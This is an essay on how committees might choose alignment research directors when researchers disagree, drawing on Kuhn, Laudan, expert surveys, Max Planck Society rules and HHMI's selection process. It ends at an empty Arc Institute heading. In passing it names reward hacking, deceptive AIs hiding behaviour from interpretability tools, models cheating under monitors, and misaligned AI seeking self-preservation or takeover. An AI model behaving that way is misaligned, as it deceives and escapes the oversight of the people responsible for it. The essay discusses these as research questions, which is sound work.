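# Choosing research directors for AI alignment when researchers disagree about what is promising

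## Why is it hard to choose a research director for alignment?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. It belongs to the wider field of AI safety, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw machines far smarter than humans as a possible threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned part of that concern into five technical research problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check.

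Alignment researchers follow different research agendas, each with its own account of the problem, its own methods and its own reasons for expecting them to help. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer neural networks, much as a programmer might work out what a compiled program does without seeing the source code. Researchers in AI control suppose that a model may be working against its developers, and look for monitoring and restrictions that keep it safe anyway. Researchers in agent foundations use mathematics to study what a goal-directed system is and how it could reason about a world that contains it. They doubt that anyone can align such a system without first understanding what one is.

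A research director is a scientist appointed to lead an institute or department, with a standing budget and the right to decide what it researches. Germany's Max Planck Society is the best-known institution that appoints such directors. Nobody approves a director's projects one by one, so the choice of director determines most of what the institute will do for years. A search committee finds, assesses and recommends candidates, and in most sciences it has a good deal of help.

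### What a committee borrows from its field

A committee looking for a director in, say, structural biology seldom judges the science from scratch. It collects judgements that the field has already made, roughly in this order:

1. Journals and conferences filter papers. Editors send each manuscript to a few specialists, who turn away work below the field's standard.
2. Citations and prizes rank people. Other scientists cite the results they build on, and prize juries pick out the work that they think mattered most.
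3. Letters compare candidates. The committee writes to referees, experts who give it their judgement of a candidate, and asks them to place that person beside named peers.
4. The committee adds up. If the papers, the citations and the letters all favour the same person, it can recommend her with some confidence, even if only one or two members could follow her work in detail.

The usual ways of judging researchers work because the judges broadly agree on what good work is. Without that agreement, reviewers can still check whether an experiment had proper controls or whether a proof is correct, so a publication record remains evidence of competence. Citation counts become less reliable, because if most citations come from people who share the author's agenda, a high count may mean only that the agenda has many followers.

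Disagreement about what is promising affects reference letters most, because comparing candidates requires referees to share a scale. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the entire current approach to AI a dead end for alignment, however good it may be for building capable systems. A referee who agreed could still say which of two interpretability researchers is the better scientist, but would presumably advise against giving either of them an institute. The candidates' allies would advise the opposite. Averaging the letters would then mislead the committee, because a candidate with three glowing letters and three dismissive ones gets the same average as a candidate whom all six referees found mediocre. The committee also partly determines the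 outcome when it chooses the referees.

### Kuhn on what the field is missing

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the standard account of the agreement that an ordinary search relies on. He called it a paradigm, meaning the shared problems, methods and model solutions by which researchers in a field judge each other's work. Scientists who share a paradigm can work on detailed puzzles without defending the foundations in every paper. In a preparadigmatic field, rival schools still disagree about problems, methods and standards.

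One of Kuhn's examples was research on electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. One school took attraction and the generation of charge by rubbing as the basic phenomena, and treated repulsion as a side effect. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid. Members of every school did competent experiments, but the schools disagreed about which experiments mattered. The dispute eased when Benjamin Franklin, working in the fluid tradition, explained the Leyden jar (an early device for storing charge) better than anyone else could. Kuhn thought paradigms generally win by outdoing their competitors on a few problems that practitioners already regard as pressing.

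In his 1977 essay "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", Kuhn responded to critics who took him to mean that scientists pick theories by mob psychology. He argued that scientists of every school share at least five criteria for a good theory. It is accurate, so its consequences agree with observation. It is consistent, both with itself and with other accepted theories. It has broad scope, explaining more than the facts it was meant to explain. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated. And it is fruitful, leading scientists to new discoveries.

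People who share all five criteria can still reach opposite conclusions. Two scientists can apply the same criterion differently, and the criteria often conflict. Kuhn's example was the choice between Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre, and Ptolemy, who put the Earth there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler overhauled it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was also inconsistent with the physics of the day, which explained why stones fall by placing the Earth at the centre of the universe. Whether it was simpler depended on the measure of simplicity. Working out a planet's position took about as much labour in either system, but Copernicus needed fewer circles to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motions. An astronomer could reasonably choose either system. Kuhn concluded that the criteria act as values, which influence a choice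 without dictating it. He saw an advantage in this, because if every scientist applied the same formula, nobody would work on a new theory until the formula favoured it.

Alignment referees seem to be in the astronomers' position, where they can disagree without any of them being careless. Someone who puts accuracy first has reason to like AI control, because a researcher can instruct a model to misbehave and count how often the monitor catches it. Someone who cares more about scope will ask whether that count would hold for a model much smarter than its monitor, and may prefer theory that has had little experimental testing so far. Interpretability researchers often appeal to fruitfulness, arguing that many other safety problems would get easier if people could understand how a network works.

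*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) tries to make Kuhn's list auditable for alignment, for instance by asking researchers to quantify their uncertainty and submit their results to adversarial testing. It also adds a sixth criterion, the margin of safety under worst-case assumptions. Norms like these would help a committee see how a candidate's work does on each criterion. But they don't change how much weight each referee gives the existing criteria, and referees can disagree about how much weight to give the sixth as well.

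### How deep the disagreement goes

Several groups have surveyed researchers about the competing agendas. Every survey was small or had self-selected respondents, so the results are much better evidence of what researchers disagree about than of how many hold each view.

The newest survey comes from CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In 2026 it asked a panel of 14 researchers to rate their agreement with 14 statements on a scale from −5 to +5. It then opened 15 polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, where visitors cast 1,444 votes. One statement, that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, bears directly on the worth of a leading research agenda. On the forum, 84% of voters agreed with it, but the panel averaged +0.4 with a standard deviation of 2.6, which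 amounts to having no common view. One panellist thought the tools would hold up if developers took reasonable precautions in training, and another expected a cat-and-mouse contest. The panel disagreed most about whether work on s-risks (risks of futures with suffering on an enormous scale) matters more at the margin than work on existential risks.

This panel is a poor sample of the field. A reader, Howie Lempel, counted about five of its 14 members as mainly animal-welfare or digital-sentience researchers, and CaML agreed. Under CaML's call for votes, one reader said he wanted to take part but could not, because his answers might range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the terms were defined. CaML came to suspect that confusion over words was contributing to the disagreement. That should worry a committee more than the averages do, since its referees will also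 be answering loosely worded questions.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written key papers, to take part in *Expert Survey*, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated areas from a list of 105 for importance and tractability, each on a five-point scale. Importance meant that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

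The variance of the ratings shows where respondents parted company. Marks spread evenly over all five points would have a variance of about 2, so a higher figure means that people crowded towards opposite ends of the scale. These are some of the areas with the most and the least agreement in the results of O'Brien and colleagues, with the two variances averaged:

| Research area | Raters (importance / tractability) | Mean importance | Mean tractability | Variance |
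|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16 / 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 0.29 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 8 / 7 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.44 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 / 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Interpretability foundations | 8 / 7 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 1.92 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 7 / 6 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.56 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 / 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 2.80 |

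In the interpretability rows, respondents agreed that testing and applying interpretability methods is valuable, but they were sharply divided over feature and circuit analysis, the detailed reverse engineering that many of those methods come from. A committee considering someone who has spent ten years on circuits could therefore receive letters that contradict each other about the work, even if nearly everyone supports its goal.

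With six or seven raters, one or two different respondents could have changed that row substantially. The wording of the tractability question also matters. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a test of two years and $10 million counts against slower and more expensive research, which is the kind of work a directorship bets on. Embedded agency, a central topic in agent foundations, ranked 59th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to score, which may partly reflect the time limit. Still, almost every respondent found some area promising, with 52 of the 53 rating at least one area 4 or higher on both scales.

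Asking machine-learning experts from outside alignment may not settle these disagreements, because experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that might escape control. On the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, academics averaged 2.93 out of 5 and safety researchers 1.29. On whether people overstate the catastrophic risks, the averages were 3.27 and 1.57.

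Only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship, so their averages are rough, but the gap is still wide. Over three quarters of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the outsiders were not hostile. But many did not know the arguments. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, or had heard only the name. Outside referees would therefore bring their own premises, including some about whether the problem exists.

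*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through the forum LessWrong. Respondents broadly agreed on which agendas looked promising, and they predicted that ranking accurately. Evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and interpretability were at the top, and theory was near the bottom. Yet respondents generally did not believe that the research was on track to solve alignment, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and his co-authors have a stake in this finding because they work for AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches, though many respondents volunteered similar concerns. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, so a committee choosing a director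 has few experienced researchers to consult.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and the interviews help explain why researchers prefer different directions. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular direction, with six in favour and two against, but its supporters differed in how much they expected from it. Evan Hubinger found it hard to imagine success without it, while Neel Nanda, a leading practitioner, called it "big if true". Disagreements about the future underlay these preferences. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven thought a takeover by misaligned AI was at least somewhat plausible, and two rejected the idea outright. One of those two, Alex Turner, argued that language models had proved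 good at understanding what people want, which weakened the assumptions behind the takeover scenario. Someone who agrees with Turner has little reason to fund an agenda designed to stop a scheming AI, however well the candidate carries it out.

McLean's interviews probably understate the range of researchers' views, because nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available to take part. Yudkowsky founded this historically influential group, and many interviewees criticised it.

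### Does alignment have a paradigm?

Researchers disagree about whether alignment is still preparadigmatic. Those who think it is can point to its unsettled boundaries. *Mind the Gap!* finds that subfields share the word "alignment" but want different things from it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It finds that people in the field would probably endorse this definition, but often treat some research on harms as marginal or as outside AI safety. The field also has no equivalent of the Leyden jar, because no agenda has yet solved a problem that the other schools consider pressing and agree is solved. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, are unlikely to count any success with today's models as a step towards making much stronger ones safe.

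On the other reading, much of alignment has become ordinary empirical machine learning. Researchers deliberately build models that misbehave, called model organisms after biology's term for species such as fruit flies, and measure which remedies work on them. The field also has some standards for judging methods, since researchers can drop one that fails. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable pieces, along with the team's decision to give that research lower priority. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues also fits this reading, since the five areas with the strongest agreement all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection.

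Some researchers go further and think present methods will be enough. Early in 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His reasons were that models trained on human writing already understand human values fairly well, and that AI progress had been smooth enough for developers to learn from their mistakes. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. He might have given a hiring committee very different advice a year earlier.

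The best reason for doubting that the standards reach far enough comes from experimental researchers in the same article. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and thinks that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models, said that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not really superhuman. Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research agreed that the real test is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Researchers have strong opinions about whether results from experiments on present models will carry over to far more capable ones, but they have no agreed way of finding out.

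Each reading therefore seems right about a different part of the work. A committee can use the field's standards to judge whether a candidate runs careful experiments and interprets them honestly, but not whether the experiments are about the right thing. The committee most needs to judge the latter, because a director chooses an institute's direction.

### Accepting an agenda and thinking it worth pursuing

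The committee can decide which agenda to pursue without knowing which is correct. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, or treating it as true, and pursuing it, or spending time working it out. Scientists often pursue ideas they don't accept, and Laudan thought this could be rational. For example, in the early seventeenth century Galileo's physics had solved far fewer problems than Aristotle's, but it was solving new ones quickly. Laudan recommended accepting the tradition with the best overall record of solving problems and pursuing the one making the fastest progress, even if it had solved few so far.

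Appointing a research director means deciding which research is worth pursuing, so the committee can ask referees whether they would want to know how the candidate's work turns out, rather than whether the candidate's account of the problem is right. A referee who expects circuit analysis to fail can still say yes, because everyone would learn something from a clear failure if the work were done well.

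Laudan's rule only partly applies to alignment, because it measures progress by solved problems and alignment researchers disagree about which problems count. Some would consider a monitor that reliably catches today's models cheating a real advance, while others would consider it irrelevant, so a committee would need signs of progress that do not depend on taking a side. Some people also object to pursuing alignment research because they fear it will make AI more capable sooner. This seems to be a minority view, since the researchers who responded to Berg and colleagues generally rejected the claim that nobody should do alignment research with some chance of advancing capabilities. A referee who holds this view will vote no for reasons unrelated to the candidate's ability.

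Laudan had in mind scientists deciding what to work on, who can change course the next year if an idea goes nowhere. An institute that appoints a director commits a budget for much longer, and it turns away other candidates whose agendas may have been equally worth pursuing.

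## How does the Max Planck Society choose its directors?

The Max Planck Society routinely makes this kind of commitment. It runs institutes for basic research in the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, funded mostly by Germany's federal and state governments. Under its statutes, the *Satzung der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2020), a director decides what scientific work the institute does, in what order and how. Many institutes have several directors, each with a department.

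The Society traces this freedom to the Harnack principle, the maxim that it should find an outstanding director and build an institute around that person. In practice, the Society plans a research direction before it considers candidates, and several bodies review the choice. A search committee that took the maxim literally could instead ignore the dispute between research agendas, appoint the best scientist and let her decide.

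### The Harnack principle and its critics

The theologian Adolf von Harnack was the first president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, the Max Planck Society's predecessor, founded in 1911. *Das Harnack-Prinzip als institutionelles Markenzeichen* (Laitko, 2015) traces all the popular versions of the Harnack principle to a remark he made at the society's 1928 general meeting in Munich. Harnack said the director was so much the central figure that one could also say "the Society chooses a director and builds an institute around him".

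Harnack's sentence of 1928 was mainly about how much depends on the director. Two years later Friedrich Glum, the society's general director, published a version that made it an instruction. According to Glum, Harnack had often said that the society should find the outstanding man first, rather than build an institute and then look for a suitable one. Max Planck, the physicist who succeeded Harnack as president, wrote in 1932 that the director was the soul of the institute and the master of the house, who chose its tasks and answered for its results.

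The historian Rudolf Vierhaus doubted that Harnack had meant to lay down a rule. He considered the remark one of Harnack's many loose and vivid phrases, and pointed out that every decision to found an institute had also rested on other arguments. He argued that nobody could define the principle strictly enough to apply it, and in 1989 he proposed dropping the term. In 2000 another historian, Rüdiger vom Bruch, asked whether the formula might even have hindered the development of German research outside the universities. The Society kept the term and has described the principle on its website as its most important one.

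Other institutions have used the term "Harnack principle" to mean something different. Laitko quotes Jörg Michaelis, a board member of the Boehringer Ingelheim Foundation, who said in 2010 that the foundation had followed the principle when it funded a new institute of molecular biology in Mainz. He meant defining the institute's topic very broadly, finding the best scientists in that field, and leaving the content, methods and goals to them. This nearly reverses Glum's order, because the topic comes before the person.

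Anyone founding an alignment institute has already picked the topic, as the Mainz foundation had. How broadly the founder defines that topic will determine which research agendas compete. A founder looking for the best person to work on keeping advanced AI under human control could choose a theorist or an experimenter, but limiting the search to interpretability would exclude most of the field from the start.

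All these versions assume that the committee can recognise an outstanding scientist. Laitko describes the principle as turning the authority of reputation into the authority of a post. This works well when a scientist's reputation is much the same throughout her field. But an alignment researcher may be famous among people who share her agenda and have little standing with everyone else, and the committee cannot use the principle to decide whose opinion should count.

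### From the president's letter to the Senate's decision

The institute, a section and the Senate share the work of choosing a director. The Society has three sections, which are assemblies of scientists: one for biology and medicine, one for chemistry, physics and technology, and one for the human sciences. Each section consists mostly of directors, plus one elected staff scientist from every institute in its area. The Senate is the Society's central decision-making body and includes politicians and business leaders as well as scientists.

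The Senate revised the procedure in November 2000, after an international commission had evaluated the Society. Under the Max Planck Society's *Regeln zum Berufungsverfahren* (2000), its rules for appointments, replacing a director involves these steps:

1. The president writes to the institute about three years before the director retires, asking for a plan.
2. The institute sets out what it wants and what this would cost. It has to consider whether to refill the post, and whether a new director should continue the existing line of research or start another. It can also propose a smaller unit, such as an independent junior research group, or the closure of the department.
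3. The section reviews the plan and looks for alternatives, taking into account the development of the research fields concerned and the priorities of the whole Society.
4. The search begins. It should cover possible candidates around the world as well as people already working for the Society, and the Senate suggested advertisements, open calls for nominations, symposia and search conferences as ways of finding them.
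5. A search committee assesses the candidates. The Senate recommended using more outsiders as members or referees, mostly from universities but sometimes from industry, and hearing everyone on the shortlist where this seemed useful.
6. The section makes a recommendation. It has to explain what is scientifically new about the appointment, and how it fits the plans for the institute, the section and the Society.
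7. The Senate decides, and the president makes the appointment.

Under the statutes, the right to propose a candidate belongs to the head of the institute or, where several directors run it together, normally to a majority of them. The Senate must hear the section before deciding, and should not appoint anyone against the section's objection. Section members who work at the institute concerned cannot vote on the recommendation. Outsiders can advise a search committee freely, but they can vote on it only if the body that set it up agrees. The institute's staff scientists also have a right to be heard. According to the Max Planck Society's *Representatives of the scientific staff*, their elected representatives take part in appointment committees.

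The statute clauses cited in the rules of 2000 still covered the same matters in 2020. A footnote in the Max Planck Society's *Ordnung zur Einrichtung ständige Wissenschaftliche Kommission* (2023), which sets up a permanent scientific commission, suggests that the members amended the statutes in June 2023. But the society's *Verfahrensordnung zur Übertragung von Leitungsfunktionen* (2023), the rules for conferring directorships, which the Senate revised that month, still cites the article on directors by its 2020 number. The basic division of powers therefore seems to have survived, though the Senate may have changed details of the search since 2000.

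### Rules against carrying on out of habit

Under the Max Planck Society's rules of 2000, an institute has to give a special justification for continuing a research direction unchanged, but not for starting a new one. The Senate presumably expected institutes to favour continuity, since a retiring director's colleagues already have the equipment and staff, and often have a former student in mind as a successor.

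This burden of proof would be useful in alignment. Suppose an institute has spent twenty years on interpretability, and the director who built the department is retiring. The scientists best placed to choose a successor would have worked beside that director for years, and some would have joined because they shared the agenda. Under the rule, they would have to explain to outsiders why the agenda was still worth pursuing. They could point to results, or to a problem that had become more pressing as AI systems changed. If they could offer only the department's reputation, the section would have good grounds to ask for something else.

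The rule also puts slow but promising research at a disadvantage. A theorist in agent foundations could make steady progress for a whole career without producing anything that impressed an experimenter. Her department would then have to justify its continuation when it had the least to show. A department that switched to a livelier topic would find this easier, even if the new topic were less important. Institutes must also explain what is innovative about each appointment, but novelty doesn't show that an idea is good.

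Under a second rule, if an institute proposes only one candidate and the section accepts that candidate, the section's recommendation should include a special justification. In a large field, this mainly prevents an institute from choosing a favourite in advance and presenting the choice as the result of a search. But the survey by Berg and colleagues suggests that alignment has few experienced researchers, so a committee looking within a single agenda might find only one person ready to run a department.

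To find a second serious candidate, the committee would probably have to look at another agenda. It would then be comparing two accounts of the problem as well as two scientists, which is awkward but better than adopting the first candidate's account without noticing. The committee could evade the rule by adding someone it had no intention of choosing, so a section that wanted a real comparison would have to ask what the institute would do if its favourite declined.

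The Max Planck Society closes a department whenever its director retires. According to the Society's recruiting page, *Director at Max Planck*, it then generally reopens the department for a new director, who rebuilds it around a new programme. An institute can therefore change its agenda without declaring the old one a failure. It can also leave the department closed, and later appointments can go to whichever field then looks more promising.

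Setting up a junior research group instead of a directorship might suit alignment particularly well, because many alignment researchers are young and some of the best may not yet have led anyone. The institute could use a small independent group to see whether a young researcher can choose problems and supervise others before offering her a department. The Society's criteria don't rule out a young director either, since they stress excellence, an innovative programme and leadership "rather than seniority".

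The Senate did not define what counts as a special justification, so how strict these safeguards are depends on the section. Most voting members of a section are directors themselves, and their own departments will eventually come up for review. They may want high standards throughout the Society, but they may also go easy on a colleague's institute in the hope that others will go easy on theirs.

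### What the procedure takes for granted

According to *Scientific Members and Emeriti*, the Max Planck Society's short official description of the process, the best internal and external experts in the relevant field take part in selecting a director. This assumes that the Society can identify those experts and that they will recognise good work, which is a safe assumption in most sciences.

The Max Planck Society lists AI under its Chemistry, Physics and Technology Section, along with astronomy, earth science, materials science and mathematics. When the section appoints a chemist, its astronomers can reasonably trust the chemists on the search committee and the outside referees, and the chemists can do the same when it appoints an astronomer. This depends on chemists broadly agreeing about who the good chemists are. If a committee on alignment split over whether a candidate's research agenda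 could work, the astronomers would have to decide which side to believe.

Their distance from the dispute could also be an advantage. An astronomer has no alignment agenda to protect, and she can tell whether a candidate answers objections or changes the subject. She can also notice when a referee's criticism of a candidate is really a criticism of an entire school of research. But scientists from other fields may not be neutral about whether AI risk is a real problem. In Field's survey, most machine-learning experts did not know some of the basic arguments for AI risk. Scientists in other fields may know even less, and someone who thinks the concern is fanciful is unlikely to find any candidate for an alignment post outstanding.

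The search across countries assumes that candidates can be compared. The Max Planck Society's statutes require exceptional scientific achievements from directors who become full members of the Society, as directors usually do. A specialist in AI control can point to monitors that caught a model misbehaving under controlled conditions, while a theorist may have proved an elegant result whose relevance to any future AI system the referees dispute. Committee members from outside the field will probably recognise the controlled experiment more easily as an achievement, so the criterion can favour one agenda even if nobody intends it to.

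Some alignment researchers also have records that look unusual to a university scientist, because they work in companies or nonprofits or publish much of their work online. The Senate recommends involving outsiders, including people from industry where suitable, which would let the committee consult referees who know this work. It would also bring in employees of companies whose commercial plans depend on some of the research findings. A researcher at an AI company might be the best judge of a candidate's experiments and still have reasons to prefer an agenda compatible with building more capable models.

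New subjects have often entered the Society through people already inside it. *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG* (2024), a history of the struggle over whether anyone could steer the Society, describes new research directions growing out of the work of existing institutes. The Society usually shaped these changes itself, even when the first suggestion came from outside or an opportunity arose by chance. Alignment would probably have the best chance of entering through an institute that already worked on AI. Researchers there could judge the experiments, but they would also tend to prefer alignment research that resembled their existing work in machine learning.

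### An alignment candidate at an existing institute

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is one plausible place for an alignment department. Suppose one of its directors will retire in three years, and a theorist in agent foundations would like the job. The president's letter goes to the institute, whose directors decide what kind of department they want next before anyone looks for candidates. If they plan for robotics, nobody will look for an alignment researcher. She needs at least one director to think that alignment belongs in the institute, or someone in the section to raise it as an alternative.

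The Max Planck Society once put out a call for director nominations on behalf of 17 institutes, including those for Intelligent Systems and Software Systems. An open call like this could help her by letting supporters from outside the institute put her name before the committee, though they could not make the institute propose her to the Senate.

The next step is to choose the search committee. The Max Planck Society's sections use committees with external specialists, but her field has several kinds of specialist. A mathematician could check her proofs without having a view on whether they matter for AI safety. A professor of machine learning could compare her publications with those of other candidates, but might recognize few of the journals or conferences. An interpretability researcher would understand why she thinks alignment is hard, but might believe that experiments on real models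 will answer her questions sooner than theorems. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably judge her by whether her theory could apply to an AI much smarter than people.

All four kinds of expert would be qualified to advise, and they could reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake. Whoever picks the committee therefore has considerable influence over the result. The rule about outsiders' votes also matters, because if the section seats alignment specialists only as advisers, the committee's voting members may all be people who don't work on alignment. If it gives the specialists votes, it has to decide which research agendas those voters should come from.

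A candidate in interpretability would probably find this stage easier. She could show the machine-learning professor experiments on real models, and the other directors might use her methods. Her opponents would still doubt that the tools will work on a system that can hide its intentions, but members of the section could understand her record without first deciding whether her opponents were right. The theorist's record would not mean much to them until she had persuaded them that her problem was real.

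If the committee backs the theorist, the section can recommend her by a simple majority, so a divisive candidate can still succeed. The directors who proposed her cannot vote, because they work at the institute. This protects the section from favouritism but excludes some of the people who know her work best. Her chances would depend on whether the committee had explained its internal disagreement clearly enough for a chemist or a mathematician to decide how to vote.

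The Senate would add little scientific expertise on alignment. Its members in November 2025 included the federal research minister, the chairs of the supervisory boards of Deutsche Telekom and Henkel, and a trade-union leader, according to the Society's *Übersicht über die Zusammensetzung des Senats der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2025). They can ask whether the search was fair, whether the post fits the Society's plans and whether the committee considered the obvious objections, but they are unlikely to know whether a theory of embedded agency will prove useful. The Society's *Governance Mission Umgang mit Risiken und Compliance* presents the appointment procedure as an example of how the Society's bodies check each other, and the Senate's check is mostly on general matters such as fairness and planning.

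The institute can therefore stop a candidate by not proposing her, and the section can normally stop her by objecting. Harnack benefited from a different system. In 1888 the Protestant church's supreme council objected to his appointment at the University of Berlin, saying his views were too unorthodox, but Emperor Wilhelm II overruled it. Laitko recounts that the emperor wrote on the appointment document that he wanted no bigots. Today's Society has no such patron to overrule colleagues who find a theorist too unorthodox. This protects it from a powerful enthusiast with poor judgement, but it also means an unusual candidate needs support from both the institute and the section.

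### A new institute with no directors

Founding an alignment institute would require a two-thirds majority in the Max Planck Society's Senate, after it hears from the relevant section. Under the Society's statutes, the head of an institute proposes new directors, but a new institute has no head. The nearest provision covers an institute whose head is not a scientific member of the Society. In that case, the president proposes candidates in consultation with the head. The statutes make no specific provision for an institute that has no head to consult.

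In practice, a committee of the section would probably find the first candidates, since the sections already prepare decisions about new institutes and new directors. The president, who sets the guidelines for research policy, would also have considerable influence. The committee would advise on the institute's purpose and also pick the person whose agenda determined how that purpose was carried out, two jobs that are separate at an existing institute. If its members defined the purpose around a favoured candidate, they would be following Glum's version of the Harnack principle closely, and comparing that candidate with others afterwards would mean very little.

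The first appointment would also influence later ones, because once an institute has several directors, a majority of them can normally propose the next. Three directors who all worked on interpretability might honestly believe that the best available scientist was another interpretability researcher. The Senate seems to have foreseen part of this problem in 2000, when it asked the sections to examine alternatives with particular care if an institute had only one or two directors. But that instruction applies with less force once there are three, which is when directors who share an agenda can form a majority.

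An alignment institute outside the Society would not have a section or a Senate unless its founders created something similar. Founders who chose the first director themselves would both propose and approve the candidate, whose critics might never be heard. They could copy the Society's safeguard by giving an outside committee the right to refuse an appointment, but they would have to fill that committee from a field whose experts disagree about what the institute should do.

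## How do HHMI and the Arc Institute choose people, and does it work?

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit that funds biomedical research, hires scientists who already run laboratories. It pays their salaries and research costs but leaves them at their universities instead of building institutes around them. The Arc Institute, a much younger nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, hires a handful of scientists and gives them laboratories in its own building. Both practise person-based funding, which means giving a researcher money for several years and letting her choose what research to spend it on.

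HHMI's slogan is "people, not projects". Nobody has to approve a research plan under this approach, so it seems well suited to alignment, where experts disagree about which projects are promising.

### Five papers and a short talk

HHMI's 2013 competition was open to scientists who had been faculty at an eligible American institution for more than five but no more than 15 years. Applicants also had to lead at least one project with a national, peer-reviewed grant of three years or more, such as one from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. They submitted a CV, a research programme of up to 3,000 words, and two statements of up to 250 words, one on past achievements and one on what the appointment would add. They also chose five of their papers, mostly recent ones, and wrote a paragraph on why each mattered.

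The choice of five papers limits the advantage of publishing a lot. DORA, a campaign against judging researchers by the prestige of their journals, says on its page *Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI)* that the five papers are a major part of both the selection and the later reviews.

HHMI received 1,155 applications. Distinguished biomedical researchers read them and picked 59 semifinalists, who gave brief talks to a review panel at HHMI's Janelia campus in April 2013. HHMI soon appointed 27 of the semifinalists. It expected to spend about $150 million on the group over five years, or roughly $1.1 million a year per scientist. Ten of the 27 already held HHMI awards for early-career researchers.

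The first readers therefore rejected 95% of applicants based on written applications without reference letters, because HHMI asked only semifinalists for references. HHMI appointed nearly half of those who reached the symposium. A scientist with an unusual record was most at risk of rejection in the first round, when she had a few pages to explain to strangers why her work mattered.

The later rounds were similar. In one, HHMI chose 26 scientists from 894 applicants, at a cost of $153 million over five years, according to the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB). HHMI planned the same sequence of expert readers, semifinalists and symposium for 2020–21, according to UW–Madison's *Learn more about being successful in the Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator* (2019). HHMI has since lengthened the term to seven years and removed the upper limit on experience, but applicants now need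 at least seven years in an independent faculty post.

HHMI also runs the Freeman Hrabowski Scholars programme for people who have led a laboratory for at most seven years. The current award is $500,000 a year for the first five years and $600,000 a year for the next five, according to UC Davis' *HHMI Application Strategy Workshop* (2026), which summarises advice from scientists whom HHMI already funds. The scientists said that HHMI does not allow journal names in applications or slides. They also described a "deletion test" of whether anyone else would have answered the same questions about as quickly if the applicant had not been there. HHMI reviews an applicant's plans for mentoring and laboratory culture separately from the science, and a weak plan can lead HHMI to reject an otherwise strong application.

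Until the late 2000s, universities nominated HHMI's candidates. When HHMI let scientists apply directly, applications rose from 200 or 300 to more than 1,000, its chief scientific officer, Jack Dixon, told the Washington Examiner. He said HHMI found people and fields through the open competition that universities would not have put forward, including bioengineering and computational science. An alignment institute would have even more reason to take open applications, since many of the researchers it might want don't work at universities.

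*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) describes how HHMI chose among nominees in the 1990s. A jury first narrowed the list, relying mostly on visible facts about each nominee's record. It looked for evidence that nominees had become independent of their mentors, above all a "big hit", an influential paper without the mentor's name on it. The jury then reviewed the remaining nominees' credentials and plans in depth.

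HHMI administrators told Azoulay and colleagues that they also valued NIH grants as a sign that someone could manage a laboratory. In the data, however, the amount of NIH money a scientist had won made no detectable difference to her chances of being chosen. The juries tended to choose people whose work was already heavily cited. Each extra paper a scientist had published as senior author that ranked among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences raised her chances by three or four percentage points.

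### Searches at the Arc Institute

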